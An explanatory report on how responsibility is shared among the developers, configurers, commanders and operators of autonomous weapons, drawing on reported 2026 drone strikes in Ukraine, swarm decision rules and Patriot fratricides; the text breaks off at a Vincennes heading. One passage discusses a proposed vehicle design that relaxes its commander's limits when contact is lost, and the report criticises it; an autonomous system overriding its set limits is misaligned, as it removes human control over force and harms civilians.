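# Shared responsibility among the operators of autonomous weapons, and how they are trained

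## The people behind an autonomous weapon and what each can be responsible for

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Despite the name, it depends on people, who train the software to recognise a truck or a fuel tank, decide where and for how long the weapon may search for targets, and order the launch. In many systems, someone also watches a screen and can stop an attack. If the weapon kills the wrong people, everyone involved had a part in it, and it can be very hard to say how large each part was. People long argued about this mostly through invented cases, but in 2026 reports of two real ones came out of the war in Ukraine.

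### Two cases from Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. People on the Russian side had programmed it to fly to that station, as Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

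The evidence that no pilot was involved is mixed. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals, and the drones of this kind that investigators examined had no antennas, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the findings. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can also follow a preloaded route. The better evidence is the minicomputer on board, a Jetson Orin from the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian specialists say they could view the terrain images it steered by and read in its code what kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, but these were from two other drones that had failed to explode. The evidence of autonomy is therefore good for this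 family of drones, but for the one that killed three people it depends on the word of Ukrainian officials.

The cause of the deaths matters a lot for blame. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and blew up there. The three people died because it steered badly on its way to a civilian site that humans had chosen. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software mistook the victims for propane tanks.

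The Ukrainian case is older and the evidence for it is thinner. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a one-off test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar roughly two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres, for about ten minutes, to a designated area. They then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software found and attacked targets (SOFX, *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, 2026). There was no link to the drones and no video. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

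Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that all of this comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He also has an interest in the matter, since he said he would love to work without Ukraine's current requirement that a person verify the target before a strike. But it seems unlikely that he would try to promote his work by admitting to a test that this rule would forbid.

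Almost nothing is public about who set up and launched these weapons. None of these reports names the Russian unit behind the July strike, its commander, or whoever loaded the petrol station into the drone as a target. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia picked those targets for its tests. Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut test, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." That "we" might mean his engineers, a military unit or both. The reports also don't say who drew the boundaries of the area or who gave permission.

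### The cast

Six kinds of people matter here, though in a small outfit one person may do several of the jobs.

The developer builds the weapon and its software. In older software, the developer wrote the rules. With machine learning, the developer supplies thousands of example images sorted into categories (Kramer mentions "river", "military truck" and "person"), and the system derives its own rules from them. Developers therefore choose the categories and the images, but they cannot list in advance everything the finished system will do. They may also work far from any army. Bondar found in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Molniya is one of several Russian projects begun by civilian engineers and volunteers at "garage" level, and that the state scaled such projects up only after they had worked in battle. In September 2026 the AI company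 Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its coding tool to write and test software for an autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The coding tool's supplier is therefore a distant contributor too, much like Nvidia, which says that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and that resellers carry it widely.

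The tester finds out how well the weapon works and in what conditions it fails, and tells the people who will rely on it. A drone expert in Kharkiv told Kramer that the July drone had been trained in virtual reality to track objects. Meduza, citing Ukraine, reports that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If that is right, Russia ran part of the test programme over an inhabited city, and the residents bore the consequences of its failures.

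The legal reviewer checks, before a force adopts a weapon, whether that force could use it lawfully. This was easier when weapons stayed the same. Armies set rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and maintain it for years, but a drone may get a software update a week later that greatly expands what it can do, as Small Wars Journal points out. The weapon in use may then differ in important ways from the one the reviewer approved.

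The configurer sets the weapon's target types, area, time limits, thresholds or software model, before or during use. One such threshold is how closely a shape must match "fuel tank" before the software treats it as one. With a lower threshold, the weapon misses fewer fuel tanks but attacks more objects it mistakes for them, such as garden sheds. Press accounts of the July strike refer to "operators" who programmed the drone, but entering a destination and a target type is a configurer's work. It was probably the last human choice that affected what the drone would attack.

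The commander decides to use the weapon at a particular place and time, for a particular purpose, and accepts the danger to anyone nearby. The operator launches the weapon, watches it, or can stop it while it is in use, and some operators do all three. According to Kokhanovskyy, whoever operated the drones near Bakhmut could only wait, after the drones had left, for piloted ones to go and look.

### In, on and out of the loop

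Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a computer runs a process while people set goals, watch and intervene. It is common outside war. An airline pilot using autopilot, for example, enters a height and a heading, watches the instruments, and takes over if something looks wrong. The person's work shifts from doing the task to judging whether the machine is doing it properly, which may require an understanding of the machine that flying by hand never did.

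People usually classify supervisory control of weapons by what happens if the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene in time.

Most AI in this war's drones has been more limited. In what soldiers call "last mile" guidance, a remote pilot picks the target and the software steers only the final stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person still chooses the target, this is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukraine as well advanced in this kind of partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical when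 engaging a target. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

Labels such as "in the loop" have two weaknesses. They describe how a person is connected to the weapon but not whether that person knows anything useful for the decision, so an operator who approves every request within a second still counts as "in the loop". They also apply to a single decision, while one attack involves several. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and software chose the tank, so two people may agree on all the facts even if one calls the drone fully autonomous and the other calls it a guided weapon with an automated last step.

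### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion about blame comes from using the word "responsibility" for five different things. Role responsibility is the set of duties attached to a person's post. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions determine the outcome. Moral responsibility is whether the person deserves blame or praise, which on most views requires that they had some control and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Legal responsibility is whether a court or military tribunal can hold the person liable under its rules. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

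Usually, someone who is responsible in one of these ways is responsible in all five, like a driver who runs a red light while texting and hits a cyclist. With automated weapons, someone can be responsible in some of these ways but not others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an operator is at the console of an air-defence battery with the human on the loop. A symbol marked hostile appears on her screen, and the battery will fire in eight seconds unless she presses a button. Her job is to stop bad shots, but all she has to go on is the label, which the computer worked out from its own sensor. She has no second radar, no time to call anyone and no way to see the aircraft herself. She lets the battery fire, and the aircraft turns out to be friendly.

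Her role responsibility is complete. Stopping that shot was her job, and she did not stop it.

Her causal responsibility is harder to determine. Pressing the button would have saved the crew, so her decision mattered. But suppose four of every hundred alerts are mistakes. She sees only the label, so she cannot tell those four from the other ninety-six. If she stops half the shots at random, she will on average prevent two mistaken shots and forty-eight correct ones. If she stops all of them, the battery is useless, and if she stops none, she has no effect. Whatever rule she follows, she will on average stop the same share of correct shots as mistaken ones. The machine alone identifies the targets, and the people who chose eight seconds and a single sensor did more to determine the result than she did.

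Most people would place very little moral blame on her. They would probably blame her more if she had been asleep, even though the aircraft would have gone down either way, so blame depends on more than causal influence. Her legal position depends on which rules apply. A criminal court that looks for intent might well acquit her, while a disciplinary hearing might still examine whether she followed her drills.

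She is the easiest to hold to account. An inquiry can find her name on the duty roster and ask why she did not press the button. It may never contact whoever chose the eight-second limit, perhaps years earlier at a manufacturer's office. An inquiry also needs records, and weapons that fly without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, as Small Wars Journal warns. Without those records, the inquiry has little evidence about anyone's role.

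### Three terms for when responsibility goes missing

A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The worry is that a machine can cause a harm that nobody intended, foresaw or could have prevented, and that blaming the machine makes no sense. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contribute a little. It is older than computers and occurs in any large organisation. It differs from a responsibility gap because people may be to blame even though an outsider has no way to work out who they are.

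Many people in the treaty debate want any use of force to be under meaningful human control, which means that people should keep enough information, time and power over an attack for it to count as their own act. There is no agreed test for "enough". United States policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is unclear in much the same way.

The July strike shows how easily these ideas can be confused. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the Russian side had "selected a target category, not a victim", and argues that once a drone is flying out of contact, people can be judged only by what they entered before launch. That fairly describes how hard it would be for a prosecutor to prove that anyone intended the three deaths. But on the Ukrainian account, people had entered a petrol station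 in a city as the target, and asking who chose it and why requires no theory of machine agency. For that choice, at least, the difficulty looks more like a problem of many hands, made worse by a wartime enemy that will not hand over its records, than a true responsibility gap.

### Where training comes in

It is fair to hold people responsible only for what someone has equipped them to understand and control. This partly means giving them the right tools, and the operator with eight seconds needed a second source of information more than she needed training. Training couldn't have given her more time, but it can change what a person is able to do with the same console. If someone had taught her that the software tends to mislabel aircraft climbing away from a nearby airfield, and drilled her in spotting that pattern, she would have begun to catch some of its errors. It would then also be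 fairer to blame her for missing one.

The same goes for the people further back. A configurer who has never seen how a lower threshold affects the number of false targets is guessing, as is a commander who sends a weapon into an area without knowing what else its software might mistake for a target. If an army puts untrained people in these posts, much of the blame for their mistakes shifts to whoever assigned them. Training is also limited, because no one can fully predict what systems that learn from examples will do, and an instructor cannot teach what the developer never found out.

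## How one use of force is divided into decisions by different people

Arguments about human control of weapons usually concern the last few seconds before an attack, when someone approves a shot or has a chance to stop it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that this focus draws attention away from earlier work, such as preparing the data that software learns from, and that a person involved only at the end may have only nominal control. Australia's official system of control, as Devitt (2023) summarises it in *Meaningful Human Command*, has five stages: design within legal limits; testing, legal review and training; strategic guidance; the decision to deploy a force; and the decision to employ a weapon, which includes targeting permissions and operating limits. Investigators may later examine any stage, so the armed forces must record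 who made each decision.

### One mission, from design to damage assessment

The invented mission below shows what each person knows at each stage. An army wants to stop enemy supply trucks that run at night along a road between two occupied villages. It has twelve small one-way attack drones whose software can recognise military trucks. The drones carry no radio because the enemy would jam it.

A developer made the first decisions about two years earlier. She chose the categories the software would learn and trained it on several thousand pictures of army trucks, mostly from summer. She had never heard of this road, but if she made no category for ambulances, nobody after her can tell the drones to spare one. Leaving out the radio was also a design decision, and it means nobody can call the drones back. She could retrain the software or add a radio, but not on the night of the attack.

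A tester then measured how often the software found army trucks and how often it picked out something else. Everyone after him relies on his figures, which hold only for the conditions he tested. If he never flew the drone over snow, he has no figures for snow, but the drone can still be used there. A legal reviewer read his results and cleared the drone for use against vehicles outside towns.

The people who make the next decisions know more about the war than about the software. The government and the high command write the rules of engagement, which state whom the force may attack and when. An intelligence officer reports that the trucks run between midnight and four and that few villagers drive at that hour. The configurer uses this two-day-old report to draw a narrow box around six kilometres of road. He selects "army truck", allows thirty minutes of searching and picks a threshold.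 The commander sees a map and a one-page summary, weighs the value of stopping the trucks against the danger to villagers, and orders the launch. She is the last person who can cancel the attack without loss. An operator launches the drones at one in the morning and cannot influence them afterwards.

At twenty past one, a drone finds a shape that scores above the threshold, and dives. Nobody decides anything at that moment.

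At dawn an analyst looks at pictures from a piloted drone and counts the wrecks. His count comes too late to change this attack, but it will affect the next one. If he lists a burnt-out milk lorry as an army truck, the commander will think the settings worked and use them again, and the developer may add the picture to the training data under the wrong label. Tom's Hardware quotes a count from the Bakhmut test that came from this kind of check, and it does not show whether the drones also attacked anything they should have left alone.

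In this mission the developer had the most influence over what the drones could distinguish, but knew nothing about the road. The operator might have seen the headlights of a wedding party from the launch site, but he could do nothing about it once the drones had gone. Only the configurer and the commander had both some knowledge of the place and some power over the attack, and only for perhaps an hour.

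### Why choosing the settings is a decision to use force

A simple example suggests that the configurer's work is more than technical preparation. Suppose that four army trucks and forty civilian vehicles use the road in an hour, more than the intelligence officer expected. At a strict threshold, the software recognises 70% of the army trucks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for army trucks, while at a looser threshold those figures rise to 90% and 3%.

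In thirty minutes, two army trucks and twenty civilian vehicles pass. With the strict setting, the drones attack an average of 1.4 army trucks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, and with the loose one, 1.8 army trucks and 0.6 civilian vehicles. Loosening the threshold therefore adds one attacked civilian vehicle for every extra truck. Doubling the search time doubles all of these numbers, as long as there are drones left, and widening the box to include a second road adds the traffic on that road.

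Whether an extra truck is worth an extra civilian vehicle is a judgment about proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. Commanders are legally expected to make that judgment themselves, as Devitt notes, and courts compare it with what a reasonable commander would have done. Here, someone made it by moving a slider, possibly without knowing what the slider did. The number on the slider may also mislead. Devitt points out that software's 95% confidence that an object is an enemy truck measures how well the object fits the model, which may not match how often the model is right on a given road.

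Whatever its settings, a drone harms no one until a commander orders its use, so the order matters as well. After the order, no person chooses anything about the target, so the human decision consists entirely of the settings and the order. The Bakhmut test is an extreme case. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the New Scientist report, describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area". Under that rule, whoever drew the area's boundary chose the victims, to the extent that anyone did.

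### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence forces have long had to make decisions in advance, because a missile crew may have only seconds to act. The hardest decision is usually what to do about an unidentified aircraft. A senior commander makes it beforehand by declaring a weapons control status for a particular area and time (U.S. Army, 2020). Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a higher order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

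Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how they treat unknown aircraft. If ten aircraft approach a battery, six may be friendly, one hostile, and three impossible for the crew to identify, perhaps because their transponders are broken. Under weapons tight the crew may attack only the hostile aircraft, but a change to weapons free lets it attack the three unidentified ones too, even though it knows no more about them than before. The commander who changed the status made that decision, probably at a distant headquarters and before the three aircraft took off.

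The statuses are crude, but every crew member can remember them and a commander can change them with a short message. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which deals with threats such as small drones, still lists them among three tools that the commander of air defence for a whole area may delegate to the tactical level. The other two are air-raid warnings and fire control orders, which direct or stop particular shots.

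Under the Army manual, a unit that loses every link to its headquarters continues under the existing rules and the last status it received, and its commander "bears the full weight and responsibility" for what it does. (The manual calls this "autonomous operations", but the term refers to a cut-off crew, not a machine.) The manual also states that commanders may delegate authority but never responsibility. These two rules are consistent only if one commander's full responsibility does not reduce another's. The cut-off commander can be fully responsible for the shot while the senior commander is still responsible for having declared weapons free.

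Some of these decisions can be reversed even after launch. A "hold fire" order requires a crew to stop missiles already in flight if technically possible, whereas "cease fire" prevents new shots at a target but lets missiles in the air continue. Patriot, the missile system whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, also accepts an "engage hold" order, which keeps its automatic mode from attacking one specified target. All of these orders require a working link, so the twelve drones over the road could not have received them.

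### Advance control directives

For weapons that will be out of contact, Devitt proposes an advance control directive, which is much more detailed than a three-way status. In it, a commander would state before the mission what the weapon may do while no one can intervene. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

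The main problem Devitt wants to solve is that people can't follow a system that reacts in milliseconds, and their attention drifts when they watch an underwater vehicle cross an ocean at a few knots. So before signing anything, the commander would rehearse the mission in a simulation that slows the fast system down and speeds the slow one up until a person can judge each choice. Lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers would take part. The team would also have to decide what the machine does not do. One of Devitt's examples is an unmanned vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help only by giving away its position.

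The finished directive would describe the weapon, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk and the records it must keep. It would also contain "responsibility lines", which separate the functions that the manufacturer designed from the behaviour that the commander authorised, and set out any duty of nearby soldiers to watch and step in. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the weapon thoroughly. As a general rule, Devitt suggests, that commander's superior should understand each directive in summary and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

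In the invented mission, this would have given an inquiry a document showing who chose the threshold, what they expected it to do and which expert told them to expect that. Devitt also takes a demanding condition from medicine, where a patient's consent is not valid if doctors withheld something important. Likewise, commanders who sign based on partial information have not really made the decision, so the blame would shift towards whoever briefed them.

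Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter in medicine, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can have a narrow set of permitted actions and won't change their minds. That helps, but the comparison has another weakness. In a hospital, a relative or doctor at the bedside reads the directive and works out how it applies, whereas an autonomous weapon's software has to work out which of the planned scenarios it is in. If it mistakes a convoy of refugees for a supply column, it will follow the wrong instructions, however carefully they were written. Directives therefore seem most promising for places with few surprises, and two of the examples Devitt gives as less controversial are searching a mine for trapped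 miners and defending a computer network.

### From human control to human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase more loosely. They want to replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for command, because they think control implies constant supervision, which defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack. They model command on the way many Western armies say they treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the subordinate, which may be a machine. Whereas Devitt's directive lists permitted actions in advance, Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine work out its own actions from the commander's intent, and even pass parts of the mission on to other machines.

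They illustrate this with a story about an unmanned ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, within the limit. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the way round would add 7%. Its message to the commander fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway because it is designed to relax the commander's limits when it loses contact. The message arrives when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves.

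Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative one would want from a good human subordinate, and for a rescue it probably is. But suppose the soldier had died on the detour. The commander had not authorised it and had little choice about approving it halfway round. The vehicle can't be held responsible. The decision that mattered was made, presumably months earlier, by whoever specified that the limits should loosen when the radio fails, and the story doesn't mention that person.

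Hepworth and colleagues insist that a chain of human responsibility always exists, and would secure accountability through the controls and norms of the whole military unit. A unit can change its procedures or apologise to a family, but investigators also need to know whom to question. Armies can give human subordinates so much freedom partly because a lieutenant who exceeds her orders will have to explain herself afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues accept that commanders and machines cannot trust each other, and settle for the commander's confidence in the machine. They say less about what would replace the lieutenant's explanation, beyond machine outputs that people can inspect.

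The rule for lost contact matters even more for weapons, which the proposal is also meant to cover. If the 5% limit had been the edge of a search area, the same design would let a drone attack outside it. Under the Army manual, by contrast, a crew that loses contact keeps its existing limits. Any directive or statement of intent should therefore specify whether the machine's limits loosen, tighten or stay the same when nobody can reach it, and name the person who made that decision.

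### Fighters, AI operators and their proxies

A third proposal, from the United States, would eventually make it shrink. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes dividing the supervision of autonomous weapons the way ancient armies divided the work on a war elephant, with one man steering while others fought from its back. Fighters supervise the weapons and concentrate on the mission, while a separate group, the "AI operators", watches the software. Their screens show activity inside the neural networks and which parts of an image the software is responding to, and they look for signs that a model is performing poorly. Several models with different designs or training data run side by side, and the AI operators can swap one for another or switch the AI off. In this report's terms, the fighter is the operator, and the AI operator is mostly a configurer who works during the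 mission.

Two arguments support this. If every weapon runs the same model, an enemy who finds a way to fool one can fool them all. And a fighter who is already supervising several weapons has little attention left for checking that their software works properly.

Jamming could cut the AI operators off, so each would have a software proxy near the fighting. The proxy learns by shadowing its human partners in simulations and live exercises, much as some self-driving software learns from drivers. While the link works, the proxy can warn them if the models behave oddly. When the link fails, it manages the models as they would have done. Because the proxy's learned behaviour may drift, Feldman and colleagues add a failsafe that follows fixed rules. The failsafe takes over after a set time without human supervision or when the AI behaves abnormally, and it may withdraw the weapon. Feldman and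 colleagues only propose this design and report no trial of it.

To see who would answer for a mistake, suppose that at 10:00 an AI operator notices that smoke is causing the current model to make errors and switches to another. At 10:05 a fighter, relying on the change, sends a drone to search a road for rocket launchers. At 10:10 jamming cuts the link and the proxy takes charge. At 10:22 the drone hits a farmer's tractor and trailer.

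Feldman and colleagues write that the AI operator "bears the accountability" for evaluating how effective and proportionate the models are. That is reasonable enough if tests had shown that the new model confuses tractors with launchers and the AI operator never read the results. But a model can't be proportionate in general, because proportionality depends on what a particular attack would gain and whom it would endanger. The AI operator, who is watching the inside of a neural network, may not know that there is a farm by the road. The fighter may know about the farm but not that the model misidentifies tractors. Judging the attack requires both facts, and each person could reasonably assume that the other has checked. Feldman and colleagues also want swaps between models to be seamless, so the fighter might not notice that the drone now makes different mistakes from the ones he has learned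 to expect.

After 10:10 neither of them could do anything. Feldman and colleagues make "the Operator or their proxy" responsible for switching off the AI when no model is suitable. A proxy can do this, but it can't be accountable for it, because it can't explain its conduct to a tribunal or suffer any consequence. One then has to look at who approved the proxy, whose habits it copied, and who decided how long it could run alone. With a ten-minute limit, the failsafe would have withdrawn the drone at 10:20 and the farmer would have lived. Setting a longer limit was one of the most important decisions about this attack, and the proposal doesn't assign it to anyone.

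Blame would be easier to assign if the fighter had to accept each new model before relying on it, and if the proxy were allowed to make the weapon more cautious but never less. Accepting each model would take time and bring back some of the workload that the scheme is meant to remove. Withdrawal also needs a definition for each type of weapon, since a reusable aircraft can fly home but a one-way drone with a warhead has to come down somewhere else.

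### How a swarm's decision rule moves responsibility

When several drones attack together, someone also has to decide how their readings combine into one action. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article about swarms in Ukraine, describes three patterns. A group may attack only when every drone's threshold is met. A large force may rely on enough of its drones getting through. Or one drone may lead while the others follow.

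The article's examples mostly concern how people organise drones and show little about software that votes. Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine sent about a hundred drones against Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, reportedly had one pilot per drone. The Ukrainian teams in the article's example of the first pattern were easy to hold to account because people confirmed each attack and left a record. Three programs that must agree with one another leave no such human confirmation. But the main argument also applies to software, because designers fix the rule long before the flight, and an investigator can't later find a human decision that the design never required.

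The choice of how many drones must agree on a target has large effects. Suppose each of three drones mistakes a civilian vehicle for an army truck 5% of the time, recognises an army truck 90% of the time, and errs independently of the others. If *p* is the chance that one drone takes a vehicle for a target, the chance that all three do is *p*³, the chance that at least two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

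| Rule for attacking | Civilian vehicle attacked | Army truck attacked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.0125% | 72.9% |
| Two must agree | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| One is enough | 14.3% | 99.9% |

With the same drones and software, the group attacks about one civilian vehicle in 8,000 under the first rule and one in seven under the last. Requiring two drones to agree looks like a good compromise, since it misses few trucks. The last row applies to the Lieber Institute's second pattern if each drone in a large force attacks on its own reading, because one mistaken drone is enough to kill the driver. That pattern is easy to confuse with requiring two to agree, because both involve "enough" drones. With a leader and followers, the error rate is the leader's 5%, however many drones follow.

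These figures depend heavily on the drones making errors independently. If all three run the same model and look at the same vehicle from the same angle, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and requiring agreement may leave the error rate near 5%. Suppose instead that the drones' views are so similar in only one encounter out of ten that they are all right or all wrong together, and that they err independently in the other nine. The unanimous rule then fails 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.0125% of the time, or about 0.51%, which is about forty times the rate in the table.

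Responsibility depends on the rule the drones use to decide whether to attack. If one drone is enough to trigger an attack, the person who set each drone's threshold matters most. If a leader drone decides, the person who configured it matters most, and the Lieber Institute asks whether that person understood what the followers would do once committed. If all the drones must agree, much depends on whoever put the same model in every drone, perhaps a purchasing official who wanted to save money. The mix of models that Feldman and colleagues propose would reduce the overlap in errors, though models trained on similar pictures may still share blind spots.

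The Lieber Institute article recommends that the legal review of a new weapon cover the decision rule, and that the reviewer be able to state where a human makes a judgment in each mode. It also asks for tamper-evident records of when the sensors agreed and how confident the software was. These records help, but they can't show whether the drones saw correctly, and an enemy may spend weeks distorting what they see. If three identical drones make the same mistake, the log will look like three separate confirmations. The reviewer therefore needs an error rate for the whole group, which can't be worked out from the 5% alone. The tester has to send the drones past the same vehicles together and count how often they are wrong at the same time.

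## How air-defence crews shot down friendly and civilian aircraft

Software that lets several drones vote on a target is new, but since the 1980s armed forces have had weapons that can pick a target and fire by themselves, mainly to defend against aircraft and missiles. Crews working with highly automated air defences have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft several times. The inquiries recorded who was at which post and what they believed, in far more detail than anything published about the drones in Ukraine.

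The American Patriot missile system is the clearest example. In its semi-automatic mode the crew is "in the loop", meaning they decide whether to fire. In automatic mode they are "on the loop", meaning the system can fire by itself while they supervise, though they can still abort a missile in flight.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The general who ran the Army's air-defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how this could have happened. John Hawley, a psychologist who had first studied Patriot in the late 1970s, took on the work. Hawley reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that American Patriot units had eleven engagements in that campaign. In nine they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down the friendly aircraft, a fratricide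 rate of 18%.

That 18% is the share of engagements that went wrong. The chance that any one friendly flight would be shot down was far smaller, because coalition aircraft flew thousands of missions. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely, since two errors in eleven are statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

### The Tornado

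Patriot's computer tracks each moving object on the radar and classifies it by features such as its speed and flight path. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Such a missile would have been aimed at the crew themselves, so the rules let them fire at it in self-defence without asking anyone, and they did.

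A British board of inquiry later found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering missiles from around the world when it could have covered only those Iraq was likely to have. The board also thought that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and found that the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the air battle. The crew therefore had little information to check the computer's label against. A configurer chose how broad to make the definition, much like the threshold for army trucks in the invented mission, and someone could have narrowed it before the war.

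### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It fired a PAC-3, a missile that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F-18, which happened to be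 there.

Nobody in this chain decided to shoot at the object on the screen. The tactical director had the authority to order a shot but either didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that he was ordering one. The battery crews were presumably better placed to know which mode their equipment was in, but they carried out the order from above. The commanders who invented the standby rule had meant to add a human decision, but they attached it to an instruction that sounds like preparation. On paper, the arrangement kept a human in the loop, because no missile could launch without a person's order.

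### Who took the blame for Patriot

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after the launch. Its members thought he had enough evidence at the time to stop it. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know the outcome to see the evidence as clearer than it was. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. He also points out that in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and their commanders encouraged.

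Hawley is persuasive about the moments after launch. To stop the missile, the tactical director had to realise that his order had fired it, and then that its target was not real. Hawley is less persuasive about the order itself, because knowing what an order will make the weapon do is a basic part of the job. But if nobody had drilled the director in the standby arrangement, which was only days old, much of the fault for his not knowing lies with the people who introduced it.

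The history of Patriot's automatic mode supports spreading the blame more widely. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system from the early 1970s built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where many tracks are ambiguous. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in each step of an engagement, so crews switched the automatic mode on. Patriot's apparent success made the Army overconfident.

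Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that developers did not fully fix this and that the operators' training did not cover it. Boards of inquiry described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a warrant officer on the investigating team later told him it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious interest in concluding that the Army should have listened, but the Army's own board reached a similar view, calling the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

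Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". Like the operator who had eight seconds and only a label to go on, such a crew adds nothing to the machine's accuracy. The F-18 case suggests that a crew can even make the outcome worse, because the standby rule was keeping the weapon from firing until someone who misunderstood the controls gave an order that let it fire. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and thinks people may be unable to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

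### Taking the decision away from the crews

The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units, and after the second incident it barred them from firing any shot without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made another fratricide much less likely, but a ballistic missile would often land before anyone could get approval. In Hawley's view, the decision removed Patriot from combat, and it was luck that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when he wrote in 2017.

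The Army later added checks to the firing process. It also used incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the computer's labels, although Hawley thinks the courses are still too short. In late 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and having crews practise confusing scenarios that included surprises. Putting a person in the loop would be of little use without such practice, as an earlier disaster at sea had shown.

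### What the crew of the Vincennes believed

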